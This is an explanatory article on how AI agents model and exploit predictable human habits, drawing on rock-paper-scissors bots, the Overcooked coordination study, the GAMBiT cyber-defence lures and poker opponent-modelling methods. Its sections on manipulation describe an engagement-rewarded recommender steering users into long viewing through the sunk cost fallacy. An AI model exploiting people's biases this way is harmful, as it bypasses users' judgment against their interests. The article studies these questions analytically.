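# How AI Agents Exploit Predictable Human Habits in Games, Teams and Recommendation

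## What it means to exploit a predictable habit

In research on games and artificial agents, exploiting a habit means gaining from another player's consistent errors. A habit, or bias, is a consistent, predictable departure from the choice that would serve the person best. Some people play rock too often, call too many bets at poker, or keep watching a series because they have already spent four hours on it. An opponent, a partner or a piece of software can prepare for an error that recurs under the same conditions, but can make little use of a one-off mistake.

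Software that exploits a predictable habit usually has two parts, a human model and a policy. The human model predicts what the person will do next, but it does not specify what the prediction is for. The policy is the rule by which the agent (the program that acts) chooses its action in each situation. Engineers often produce the policy by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The program plays many rounds, perhaps against the human model instead of a real person, and actions that brought more reward become more frequent. The quantity that the agent is trained to maximise is called its training objective.

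### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose a person playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, and a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. An agent that always plays paper beats rock, draws with paper and loses to scissors, so it averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors would average −0.25. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, the policy with the highest average score against a given way of playing.

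The cautious alternative is to play a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In this game, both players choose each move with probability one third. An agent that does this averages 0 a round against any opponent, so nobody can make it lose in the long run. But it gives up the 0.25 a round it could have earned against the rock-heavy player.

Always playing paper has the opposite fault, because someone who notices will play scissors and win 1 a round. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define a policy's exploitability as the most an adversary can win against it beyond the value of the game, which is what that adversary would get if both sides played the equilibrium. The adversary is assumed to know the policy and respond perfectly. The value of this game is zero, so random play has an exploitability of 0, always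 playing paper has 1, and the person in the example has 0.25.

An agent can also mix the two strategies. If it plays paper with probability p and otherwise plays at random, it gains 0.25p a round on average but could lose as much as p. When p is 0.2, the average gain is 0.05 and the possible loss is 0.2. McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff can fall at most ε below a safe value, so this mixture is ε-safe with ε equal to p.

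Lowering p makes the bet smaller but doesn't improve its odds. Suppose the person has caught on in a fraction q of the rounds and plays scissors in those. The agent then averages 0.25p(1 − q) − pq, which is positive only if q is below one fifth, whatever the value of p.

The agent can improve the odds by choosing its deviation more carefully. If it takes the extra paper entirely from scissors, it plays rock a third of the time, paper two thirds and scissors never. This earns as much from the rock-heavy player as the mixture with p at two thirds, but it halves the possible loss because the agent's remaining rocks beat the scissors of anyone who tries to punish it.

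| Agent's policy | Average gain per round from the rock-heavy player | Most it can lose per round to someone who knows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Each move one third | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with p = 0.2, otherwise random | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Paper with p = 2/3, otherwise random | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3, scissors never | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1.00 |

In some games, an agent can't exploit a habit without risking an equal or greater loss if it has misjudged its opponent. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows this for matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. It measures how far an agent falls short of a perfectly informed player, both when its belief about the opponent is right and in the worst case when it is wrong. The two shortfalls always add up to at least 2. An agent that ignores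 the belief falls short by 1 in each case, while one that trusts it completely falls short by 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. Poker has far more decision points, and poker programs rely on deviations that earn a lot for little added risk.

Real people are less lopsided than the invented 50/25/25 player. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had 52 students play 300 rounds each against a program. On average the students chose rock 106.6 times, paper 96.3 times and scissors 97.1 times. Always playing paper against those averages would earn about 0.03 a round, which hardly justifies the risk of being exploited in turn. Yet the program beat more than 95% of the students, and one version of it finished about 36 wins ahead on average. It used the order of a player's moves as well as the totals. Most of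 what is exploitable in a person's play seems to be in what they do after a given run of moves.

Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, found a smaller edge for the program in a larger sample. Their 298 players lost to a learning program by an average of 15.4 net wins over 300 rounds, but the standard deviation was 28.1, so a fair number of players must have come out ahead. Players also switched abruptly from one rule of thumb to another. These switches coincided with a sharp recovery against the program, because its latest predictions had just become outdated.

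### Contests, partnerships and what lies between

In a zero-sum game such as rock, paper, scissors, whatever one player wins the other loses. In a cooperative game, also called a common-payoff game, the players share a single score. Most situations in life are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly overlap. Examples include haggling over a price and the trust game, in which one player hands over money that the other may or may not return.

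A human's mistakes can help an AI agent that competes with them and hurt one that cooperates with them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, an agent that assumes a perfect opponent picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, an agent that assumes a perfect partner picks the branch that could earn 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result on the tree.

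An agent that ignores human habits wins less than it could in a contest, and in a partnership it can fail outright. Carroll, Shah and their coauthors tested this in a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, where two players share a kitchen and a score. They trained some agents only with copies of themselves or with other agents, and another with a model built from recorded human play. In most kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored higher with real people, even though the model predicted those people rather poorly. This was an example of distribution shift, in which a model loses accuracy in situations unlike those it was trained on.

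### Exploitation, influence and manipulation

In game theory, exploiting a person's habit means gaining from it. An agent that plays paper against someone who often plays rock is exploiting that habit, and it need not change anything about the person to do so. Whether this harms the person or breaks the terms they accepted is a separate question. In ordinary speech, "exploitation" is an accusation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines it as taking unfair advantage of someone. The entry also notes that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in the opponent's defence, and game theorists use the word in that sense.

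Influence is any effect of the agent's behaviour on what the person does, wants or believes. It is common, and much of it is welcome. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a news recommender that changes readers' beliefs by keeping them informed.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or misleads a person's judgment, usually against their interests. The same paper describes a recommender, rewarded for engagement, that steers people into a long video series. They keep watching because of the hours they have already put in, rather than because they still enjoy it. This is also exploitation, since the system gains from a known bias (the sunk cost fallacy), but here it gains by changing what the person does.

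Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that stress bypassing reason, those that stress trickery and those that stress pressure, and finds difficult cases for all of them. Most people consider nagging manipulative, yet nothing about it is hidden. A surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of the equivalent 10% death rate uses a known bias, possibly for the patient's good, and the literature is split on whether that counts as manipulation. For use in experiments, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and rational persuasion as offering evidence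 that the person is free to scrutinise.

### When exploitation is objectionable

Three questions decide most cases: did the person accept a contest, do they lose by it, and could they notice and respond?

Accepting a contest changes what the other side may do. Suppose a program threw a few rounds of rock, paper, scissors so that its opponent came to think of rock as lucky. That would be misleading, but the encyclopedia's article on manipulation suggests that misdirection in games may not be wrong, because the players have agreed to a setting where it belongs. The agreement has limits, though, and it matters what people knew when they made it. Wang and colleagues checked before play that each student understood the opponent was an AI. Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, didn't tell participants who or what they were playing. This hardly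 matters when course credit is at stake, but it would matter a good deal to someone who opened a chat window for advice and didn't know they were in a contest.

Loss is hard to define because it has to be measured against a baseline. Wang and colleagues paid their students by results, on a scale that would give an equilibrium player 50 yuan on average. One student lost 198 rounds, drew 55 and won 47, which earned about 27 yuan. That was 23 yuan less than random play would earn on average, but 27 more than the student would have made by staying at home. Choosing a baseline is even harder outside the laboratory. Carroll, Chan and their coauthors point out that it isn't enough to compare people with how they were before they met a system, since people change anyway, often for the better.

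An exploiter can also be at fault when the other person loses nothing. In an example from John Locke, retold in the encyclopedia's article on exploitation, the captain of a ship in distress pays 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. The captain is better off with the anchor than without it, but Locke still thought the price unjust. Akbulut and colleagues make a parallel point about manipulation by distinguishing harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They hold that trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if the attempt fails.

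The chance to notice and respond is the easiest of the three to measure, and Brockbank and Vul did so by having 194 undergraduates each play 300 rounds against one of eight bots. Each bot tracked one kind of pattern in the player's moves and played to beat it. The two simplest bots kept only three counts, such as how often the player repeated a move, switched to the move that beats it, or switched to the move that loses to it. People beat these bots, which means they had found the bots' own habits and exploited them. The three most complex bots kept 27 counts, for example of what a player did after each possible pair of previous moves, and they won reliably. Only 8 of 46 people broke even or better against the two strongest.

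Those players were still stuck, even though they could see the result of each round and a running score, and those facing the hard bots reported on a questionnaire afterwards that they had tried as hard as everyone else. People using a shop or a news feed have no scoreboard, so they can probably detect less. A person who can respond gets some protection from the contest itself. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) reports that when one player kept choosing the move that beats a rival's most frequent recent one, the rival's later play tended to become more random. This is only weak evidence, because the study had nine participants.

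### A good partner and a good cheat

None of the three questions is about how well the agent predicts the person. Accuracy is easy to test, but forbidding models above some level of it would rule out good partners along with cheats, because both need the same accuracy. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) makes this point about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. It calls this ability "dual-use" because cooperation generally requires it, and so do manipulation and deception.

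The *Overcooked* experiment illustrates how the reward determines whether an agent uses a person's habits to help or harm them. Carroll, Shah and their coauthors treated the human model as part of the game environment and used reinforcement learning to train a policy that scored well alongside it. The reward was soups delivered, which both players wanted, so the policy adapted to the human's habits in ways that benefited both. If the reward were instead points taken from the other player, the same human model and learning procedure would favour policies that turn those habits against the person.

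Carroll, Chan and their coauthors say that a system has an incentive to behave in some way if the behaviour raises its reward during training, whether or not its designers intended it. A recommender rewarded for viewing time therefore has an incentive to exploit users' sunk cost fallacy from the start of training. Whether it does so depends on how much data it has, how far ahead it optimises and how easily its outputs can influence people.

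## How a system learns a person's habits

A model of a person usually assigns a probability to each thing the person might do next, given their situation and what they have done so far. Designers can write in known biases by hand, use a formula in which people usually pick the better option but make random errors, or fit a flexible model to long records of behaviour. Hand-written rules need little data but are only as good as the designer's understanding of psychology. A fitted model can learn habits that nobody has identified, if it has enough data.

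### Biases written in by hand

GAMBiT (Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats) is a cyber-defence project that tries to infer the biases of people breaking into a computer network and use those biases against them. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funds it through its ReSCIND programme. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) quotes the programme's aim as using "well-established cognitive vulnerabilities and human limitations to impede cyber attackers".

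The declared purpose here is to exploit the intruder, which is arguably legitimate. The intruder loses time and the chance to steal data, and has no right to a network that doesn't deceive them. But they haven't agreed to a contest, and the method depends on their not noticing it. The wrong the intruder is doing justifies the method, so the same techniques would be much harder to defend if a shop used them on its customers.

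*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates an attacker's biases from network intrusion alerts and traffic records. A language model turns the alerts into a time-stamped list of attack techniques, and rules add details such as whether each attempt succeeded. A simulated defender then compares the attacker's actions with five hand-written profiles, one for each bias, and updates the probability it assigns to each. The five probabilities sum to 1.

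| Bias | What it means | What raises the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than equal gains | Choosing techniques with a low risk of detection |
| Base-rate neglect | New evidence outweighs how common something is | Repeating what just worked, or dropping what just failed |
| Confirmation bias | Evidence against a belief counts for too little | Using a technique that keeps succeeding less often than experts expected |
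| Sunk cost fallacy | Past effort becomes a reason to carry on | Returning to a target that is no longer worth the cost |
| Availability | Whatever comes readily to mind seems more important | Going for accounts or machines with names like "admin" |

Under the sunk-cost rule, the attacker carries on as long as the expected reward is at least −λ times the sunk cost, where λ is the strength of the bias. If λ is 0, the attacker gives up as soon as the expected reward turns negative. If λ is 0.5 and the attacker has already spent 10 units of effort, they carry on until they expect to lose more than 5.

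Such rules are weak because sensible behaviour can trigger them. Repeating what works and dropping what fails is a reasonable way to learn about an unfamiliar network, yet it counts as base-rate neglect. An attacker who persists with a failing technique can score for confirmation bias instead. The five probabilities also sum to 1, which leaves no probability that an attacker has none of the biases. Beltz, Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem for availability, since it is rational to try accounts with "admin" in their names when administrators' accounts often do have such names.

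The project treats loss aversion inconsistently. Its model counts caution as evidence of loss aversion, a rule that a follow-up from the project, *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025), describes as simplified. But the lure that the team planted to trigger loss aversion was meant to produce risky behaviour. It was a file of notes containing login details, which offered a fast but risky alternative to a slower, more reliable route. The designers reasoned that the slow route would feel like a loss of time. Taking the bait would therefore count as loss aversion under the lure's design, but as the opposite under the model's rule.

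The team tested its lures on 61 people with hacking skills, who each spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated business network of 38 machines. Twenty formed a control group whose network had no lures. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) list the recorded data, which include keystrokes, commands, network traffic, personality tests and hourly questionnaires. The control group aimed 67.8% of its commands at machines on the route to the valuable data, compared with 49.5% for the later of the two groups that faced lures. The control group also got further into the network, though that difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0495).

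Together, the lures probably made the attackers work harder. There is much less evidence that each one worked through the bias it was named after. Fake administrator accounts, planted to exploit base-rate neglect, did not significantly change how often attackers went for administrator accounts. A decoy also wastes an unbiased attacker's time, because the attacker can't know in advance that it is a decoy. Because the team placed every lure beforehand, the experiment didn't test whether a defender could infer an attacker's bias and then choose the right lure for it.

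### Noisy-choice formulas

A simpler model assumes that people tend towards the better option without always picking it. The usual formula is the softmax rule:

P(a) = exp(β · v(a)) / Σ exp(β · v(b))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, v(a) is what that option is worth to them, and the sum in the denominator runs over all options b. The number β measures how reliably they choose the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their choices approach the best response.

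For someone facing the earlier player who chose rock half the time, paper is worth 0.25, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. With β at 4, the three exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 4.09. Dividing each by that total gives a 67% chance of paper, 24% of rock and 9% of scissors. With β at 20, the chance of paper is 99%.

A designer fits the model by finding the β that makes the recorded choices most probable. Someone who played paper 42 times, rock 33 times and scissors 25 times in 100 rounds against this opponent would have a β of about 1. A short record is enough because β is the only number to learn.

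The formula treats errors as noise, which makes it less useful for finding habits. It reflects people's tendency to make minor mistakes more often than serious ones, but it gives two equally good moves the same probability, so it cannot represent a simple preference for rock. Designers can get round this by adding a bonus to the value of a favourite move or of repeating the last one. Similar adjustments produce models of biased teammates. In a family of formulas called experience-weighted attraction, each move has a running score based on the rewards it has earned and those it would have earned had it been played, and a rule like softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

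β also does not carry over safely from one situation to another. If every prize in the example were ten times larger, the formula with β at 4 would predict paper practically every time, although larger point values alone would not make people near-perfect players. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, found a related problem in more than 90,000 decisions from over 2,400 small two-player games. A neural network predicted those choices better than the leading theories did. When the researchers rebuilt the network in a form they could interpret, they found that people's ability to respond well and to reason about the other player depended on the game's complexity. A single β for all games would therefore overestimate how well people play complex games and underestimate how well they play simple ones.

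### Models fitted to records of play

The simplest model of this type is a table of counts, like those in the rock-paper-scissors bots described earlier. A nine-count table records how often the person followed each move with rock, paper or scissors. If they followed rock with paper 12 times out of 20, the model gives paper a 60% probability after rock. Its input is the sequence of past moves and its output is a probability for each possible next move.

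Longer patterns need more data. A 27-count table distinguishes nine situations, so a game of 300 rounds provides only about 33 examples of each. Going back one more move would reduce that to about 11. A recurrent neural network replaces the fixed table with a compressed summary of the history, which it updates each round, and training determines what goes into the summary. A drawback is that people can't easily tell which habit the network has learned.

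Centaur is a much larger model of this kind, a language model further trained on human choices. Pirolli (2025) reports in *Not Even Wrong* that it was trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experimental tasks, and that it predicted behaviour better than every specialised model for those tasks. Pirolli objects that predicting behaviour doesn't explain the thinking behind it, but someone who only wants to win doesn't need that explanation.

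*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicts choices well but behaves differently from people when it generates a participant's choices by itself. One likely reason is that a prediction test supplies the person's real history at every step, whereas a simulation runs on the model's own earlier output, so small errors can build up. This matters for exploitation because researchers have trained adversaries against neural models that stand in for people.

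Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, looked for a model that predicted as well as a neural network but that a person could read. They used rock-paper-scissors games that Brockbank and Vul had collected, in which 411 people each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 bots, making 129,087 choices in all. Wang and colleagues also had several language models play the same bots, and each model made 90,000 choices.

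The method searched through short computer programs, starting with one that gave each move the same probability. A language model proposed changes to the code, an automatic procedure fitted the new program's parameters to the data, and a score rewarded simplicity and accurate predictions on games not used for fitting. High-scoring programs became the starting points for further changes. The best program for the human data predicted people's moves about as well as a recurrent neural network did, and clearly better than an extended version of experience-weighted attraction.

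Many programs scored almost equally well, so the researchers examined the simplest one within a small margin of the best. It has a table of how well each move has done after each combination of the two players' last moves, a simple count of the opponent's moves, and a tendency to repeat the player's own last move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, which newer models have since replaced, track the opponent in more detail, with counts that depend on what came before. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, and don't claim that people or language models work this way.

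### What people notice in others and in themselves

The human program fits reasonably well with which bots people could and couldn't beat. In the first experiment of *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (Brockbank and Vul, 2024), people played against seven bots that each followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time. Four of the patterns depended on a single earlier move, such as choosing whatever would beat the bot's own last choice. People won between 59% and 67% of rounds against these four bots, compared with 33% by chance. A player can do that by learning which move wins after each situation, without any real understanding of the opponent.

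Two other bots changed their behaviour depending on whether they had just won, lost or drawn, and people won only about 40% of rounds against them. Even in the last 100 rounds, people had learned only part of the pattern and won reliably only after a draw. The hardest bot's choice also depended on its own move in the previous round, and people won 34% of the time against it, no better than chance. The strongest language models did better than people against most of the bots but also failed against the hardest one.

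In the second experiment, described earlier, the bots looked for patterns in the person's own play. Three bots with nine counts each fell between the simple bots, which people beat, and the complex bots, which beat people. People beat one of the three and roughly broke even with the other two. One of those two tracked how people changed their move after a win, a loss or a draw. Earlier studies had often found that people repeat a winning move and abandon a losing one, so this bot had a well-documented habit to exploit. People seem to have followed the habit less once an opponent was exploiting it.

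Players can escape a bot this way without knowing what it tracks. Brockbank and Vul simulated players who rotated through the moves in a fixed order against one of the simple bots, which tracked how each of the player's moves related to the bot's previous move. About 36% of the simulated players finished about 40 to 80 wins ahead. Most of the others came out roughly even, but around one in ten lost every round. Rotating is therefore a good strategy for someone who continues while it wins and stops when it loses. The results suggest that the real participants did something like this. If so, they only had to notice that they were losing, although this was not enough against the most complex bots.

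### Beating a biased player without seeing the score

Even a very poorly informed player can exploit an opponent who never adapts. Blum and Dutz (2024) studied this in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, where the player sees only the opponent's moves and never learns which moves beat which or who won a round. The opponent knows the rules but follows a deterministic, biased strategy, and the player knows which bias it is. Blum and Dutz proved that for several such biases the player can still win nearly every round.

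One of their opponents commits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an outcome that hasn't come up for a while is "due". It finds the move the player has used least often and plays whatever beats it. In rock-paper-scissors, the player can proceed as follows.

| Rounds | The player's moves | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Rock, paper, scissors | In round 3 only scissors is unused, so the opponent plays rock. The player learns that rock beats scissors. |
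| 4–6 | Scissors, paper, rock | In round 6 rock is the least used, so the opponent plays paper. The player learns that paper beats rock. |
| 7–8 | Rock, paper | The player has now used scissors twice and the other moves three times each. |
| 9 onwards | Paper every time | The opponent expects scissors and plays rock, so the player wins. |

As long as the player keeps playing paper, the opponent still considers scissors overdue and plays rock for the rest of the game. In a 300-round game, the player is certain to win the last 292 rounds. In a game with n possible moves, the winning streak starts by round 3n.

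The player learns to exploit other biases just as quickly. An opponent who always plays whatever beats the player's last move loses every round after the first four. An opponent who repeats a winning move and otherwise switches to the next one in a fixed order wins or ties at most 13 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, however long the game.

The difficult part is learning which move beats the predicted one. Blum and Dutz construct a six-move game in which a player predicts the opponent correctly in every round but has a mistaken idea of the rules that fits everything seen so far. The player expects to win every round but loses two out of three and draws the other. The method against the gambler's fallacy therefore spends its first six rounds getting the opponent to show which moves win. An opponent who always played the same move would be perfectly predictable but would not reveal which move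 beats it.

These are mathematical results about idealised opponents who can't randomise or change strategy. The player must also know the opponent's bias, or at least know that it belongs to a set of biases that can be told apart or beaten by the same method. Some biases allow neither. For example, an opponent who plays the best reply to the last move looks exactly like one who plays the worst reply in a game with the rules reversed, so a player who can't rule either out has no guarantee of doing better than breaking even. The strictest condition is that the opponent keeps playing rock even after losing to paper hundreds of times. People may well fall for the gambler's fallacy, but they would probably stop playing rock long before then.

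### Where the models fail

Exploiting a habit changes the situation in which the person showed it, so distribution shift is hard to avoid. Brockbank and Vul first recorded games between pairs of people and used them to estimate how much an opponent could win by exploiting each of eight patterns. The estimates ranged from about 40 to 90 net wins over 300 rounds. When bots tried to exploit those patterns, the bots' average results ranged from about 50 net losses to 50 net wins.

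The two sets of figures were still closely correlated (0.96), so the records were a good guide to which habits were easiest to exploit, but not to how much a bot would gain by exploiting them. Part of the gap between the estimates and the bots' results comes from the idealised assumptions behind the estimates. But a bot that merely failed to find a pattern would break even, so the bots that lost must have been playing against people who had found a pattern in the bots' play.

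A model can follow people who change by giving less weight to old rounds, but then it has less data to learn from. A 27-count table that used only the last 30 rounds would have about three examples of each situation. A longer memory gives steadier estimates, but the agent takes longer to adjust when a player abruptly switches to a new rule of thumb, as the players in Arai and colleagues' experiment did.

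A model of people's habits can also be inaccurate because its data came from players who behave differently from people. In Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues' study, the program that best described people was significantly worse at predicting language models, and the programs for language models were worse at predicting people. Developers who use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants may therefore train an agent to exploit habits that people don't have.

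Even with the right players, averaging their play can hide every exploitable habit. Suppose a third of players choose rock half the time and split the rest evenly between paper and scissors, another third favour paper in the same way, and the rest favour scissors. The average player then chooses each move a third of the time, so a model of that average contains nothing to exploit, although each real player would lose an expected 0.25 points a round to an opponent who knew their favourite. The program for human play in Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues' study models the average player, and they expect that expert players would show a more sophisticated picture of their opponents.

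Averages are also misleading in GAMBiT. The share of commands that attackers aimed at the right machines varied much more among those who faced lures (a standard deviation of 24 percentage points) than in the control group (13 points). The lures' effect also differed between the more and less skilled attackers. A defender who relied on the average effect would overestimate how much the lures affect some attackers and underestimate it for others.

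A system can start with the group's habits and adjust to the individual as evidence comes in, but this takes time. If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, it takes about 50 rounds on average before the evidence favours that pattern over random play by 20 to 1. A poker site or a video service can quickly collect that many choices from one person. An agent haggling over a single sale may see only three or four offers, so it has to rely mostly on how people generally behave.

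## Turning a model of a poker opponent into winnings

A poker player bluffs by betting with a weak hand in the hope that the opponent will fold, which means giving up the hand and with it the pot (the money that both players have already bet). Suppose the pot is P, the bluffer bets B, and the weak hand is certain to lose if the opponent calls, or matches the bet. The bluffer wins P when the opponent folds and loses B when the opponent calls. If the opponent folds with probability f, a bluff earns on average

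f · P − (1 − f) · B

A bluff of B into a pot of P makes money on average if the opponent folds more than B/(P + B) of the time. For a pot-sized bet, the opponent has to fold more than half the time. Against someone who folds 60% of the time, each pot-sized bluff earns an average of 0.6P − 0.4P = 0.2P.

If that person notices and stops folding, each bluff loses the whole bet, which is five times what it used to earn. Constant bluffing is therefore no longer profitable once the person has caught on in more than one hand in six.

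An agent that knows nothing about its opponent needs a bluffing rate that no opponent can exploit. Suppose that in the last round of betting the agent has an unbeatable hand half the time and a hopeless one the other half, and the opponent can only call or fold. The agent always bets the size of the pot, P, with the unbeatable hand. At equilibrium it also bets P with half of its hopeless hands, so one bet in three is a bluff. A caller risks P to win 2P, so calling and folding pay equally well, and the agent earns an average of 0.75P a hand whatever the opponent does. If it instead bluffs with every hopeless hand, it earns 0.8P against an opponent who folds 60% of the time, a gain of 0.05P. But it earns only 0.5P against someone who always calls, so its exploitability is 0.25P a hand.

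### Beating professionals without modelling them

The first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips, did not try to model individual opponents. In 2017, Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists in the two-player game in a 20-day match of 120,000 hands with a prize pool of $200,000 (Brown and Sandholm, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, 2017). Libratus used no records of human play. It played a simplified version of the game against itself until it had an approximate equilibrium strategy, and in the later rounds of each hand it worked out a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached.

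Libratus analysed its opponents' bets only to find gaps in its own strategy. When the professionals bet amounts that its simplified version of the game left out, the program could add those amounts and compute equilibrium replies to them. Sandholm told the trade magazine R&D World that programs usually look for mistakes in an opponent's strategy, and that this leaves them open to exploitation if the opponent changes strategy.

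The match would also have provided little data for modelling anyone. Luck hides differences in skill for a long time in poker. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) estimates that even in limit hold'em, a simpler version with fixed bet sizes, a player who is better by a hundredth of a small bet per hand needs over a million hands to be 95% sure of finishing ahead. The paper typically used 5 million hands to model a single poker program, whereas Libratus played each professional for an average of 30,000.

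Pluribus extended the approach to six players in 2019. It beat tables of five professionals by about $5 a hand, again using a base strategy it had learned by playing against itself. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing, so the evidence that Pluribus played well was its results rather than a proof. Its developers kept the source code private because they feared people would use it to cheat online.

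Near-equilibrium play wins from weak opponents, but more slowly than it could. As Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) point out in *AlphaExploitem*, programs that play this way treat each hand separately, so they play the same way against a stranger as against someone who has folded too often for a thousand hands. Opponent modelling has been slow to offer a good alternative. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) judges its effectiveness in games with hidden information to be "quite limited" so far.

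### Hedging against a wrong model

The obvious way to use an opponent model is to compute the best response to it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling tried this against poker programs in two-player limit hold'em. They counted how often each program folded, called or raised in each type of situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies. Each response won heavily against the program it targeted but lost to most of the others.

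The compromise they proposed is the restricted Nash response. It takes four steps.

1. The designer builds a model of the opponent and chooses a number p between 0 and 1.
2. The designer sets up a modified game with a hidden coin flip before each hand. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model. Otherwise the opponent plays freely.
3. The opponent sees how the coin landed and the agent does not. The free opponent also knows that the agent is trying to exploit the model, and plays to punish it.
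4. A solver finds an equilibrium of the modified game, and the agent plays its side of that equilibrium in the real game.

At p = 0 this gives ordinary equilibrium play and at p = 1 the best response to the model. In between, the agent maximises

p · (gain against the model) − (1 − p) · (exploitability)

with both quantities measured from the value of the game. The second term is there because a free opponent always does whatever hurts the agent most.

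In the bluffing example, bluffing with every hopeless hand gains 0.05P against the model and has an exploitability of 0.25P. It is therefore worth doing only when 0.05p exceeds 0.25(1 − p), that is, when p is above five sixths. Below that, the agent keeps to the equilibrium rate.

For the earlier rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time, the calculation gives three policies, depending on p. The agent plays at random when p is below two thirds. When p is between two thirds and eight ninths, it plays rock a third of the time, paper two thirds of the time, and never scissors. When p is above eight ninths, it always plays paper. The middle policy is the one that earned as much as a mixture of paper and random play, with half the possible loss.

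*Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) describes a simple way to mix the best response with the equilibrium strategy, which is to flip a biased coin before each game to choose between them. The agent then adopts every feature of the best response in the same proportion, including the worthless ones. When two moves earn the same against the model, a best-response calculation may choose either, even if one would be disastrous against anybody else. The restricted response, by contrast, deviates from equilibrium only if the gain against the model outweighs what an opponent free to play any strategy would win from the deviation, so it can find strategies that the simple mixture could not.

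Johanson and his coauthors proved that no policy can earn more against the model than the solver's policy without being more exploitable. Any policy that did would score higher under the formula, so the solver would have chosen it. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) add that the free opponent generally won't play the original game's equilibrium, because it is reacting to an agent that has departed from that equilibrium. Responding to a blend of the model and an equilibrium player would therefore produce a different, less cautious policy.

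The difference was large in practice. One opponent, A60, was a failed experimental program that played very badly. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Agent's policy | Against A60 | Average against seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | +7 |
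| Near-equilibrium play | +93 | +51 |

Best responses lost much of their value even when the opponent was only slightly different. Two of the programs used the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to one program won 75 against the other, while the best response to that other program won 106. For restricted responses, the corresponding figures were 105 and 111.

The researchers also built an adaptive player that chose among four ready-made counter-strategies during a 1,000-hand match, based on which had been winning. It did better than near-equilibrium play against two programs it had no model of when it chose among restricted responses, but did badly against them when it chose among best responses.

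### Trusting the model only where there is data

With a single value of p, an agent relies equally on every part of the model, although it sees some situations thousands of times and others never. In the 2007 method, the model had the opponent call in any situation missing from the records. Johanson and Bowling found that restricted responses could exploit these assumed calls. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the agent both easier to exploit and less profitable.

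The method also depended on which opponent the modelled program had faced in the recorded games. It worked with games against Probe, a crude program that never folds and so leads its opponent into every kind of situation. It failed with a million games the modelled program had played against itself, because those left too many situations unexplored. This would be a serious obstacle with people, because records of human poker cover the situations that players chose to enter, and few people would agree to play a million hands against Probe.

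Johanson and Bowling's solution, data-biased response, sets the probability separately for each decision point. One of their formulas is

p = p_max · n / (n + s)

where n is the number of times the agent has seen the opponent act at that point, p_max is a ceiling, and s controls how quickly confidence grows. With p_max and s both equal to 1, the opponent must follow the model half the time after one observation and 90% of the time after nine. Where there are no observations, p is zero and the agent prepares for a perfect opponent.

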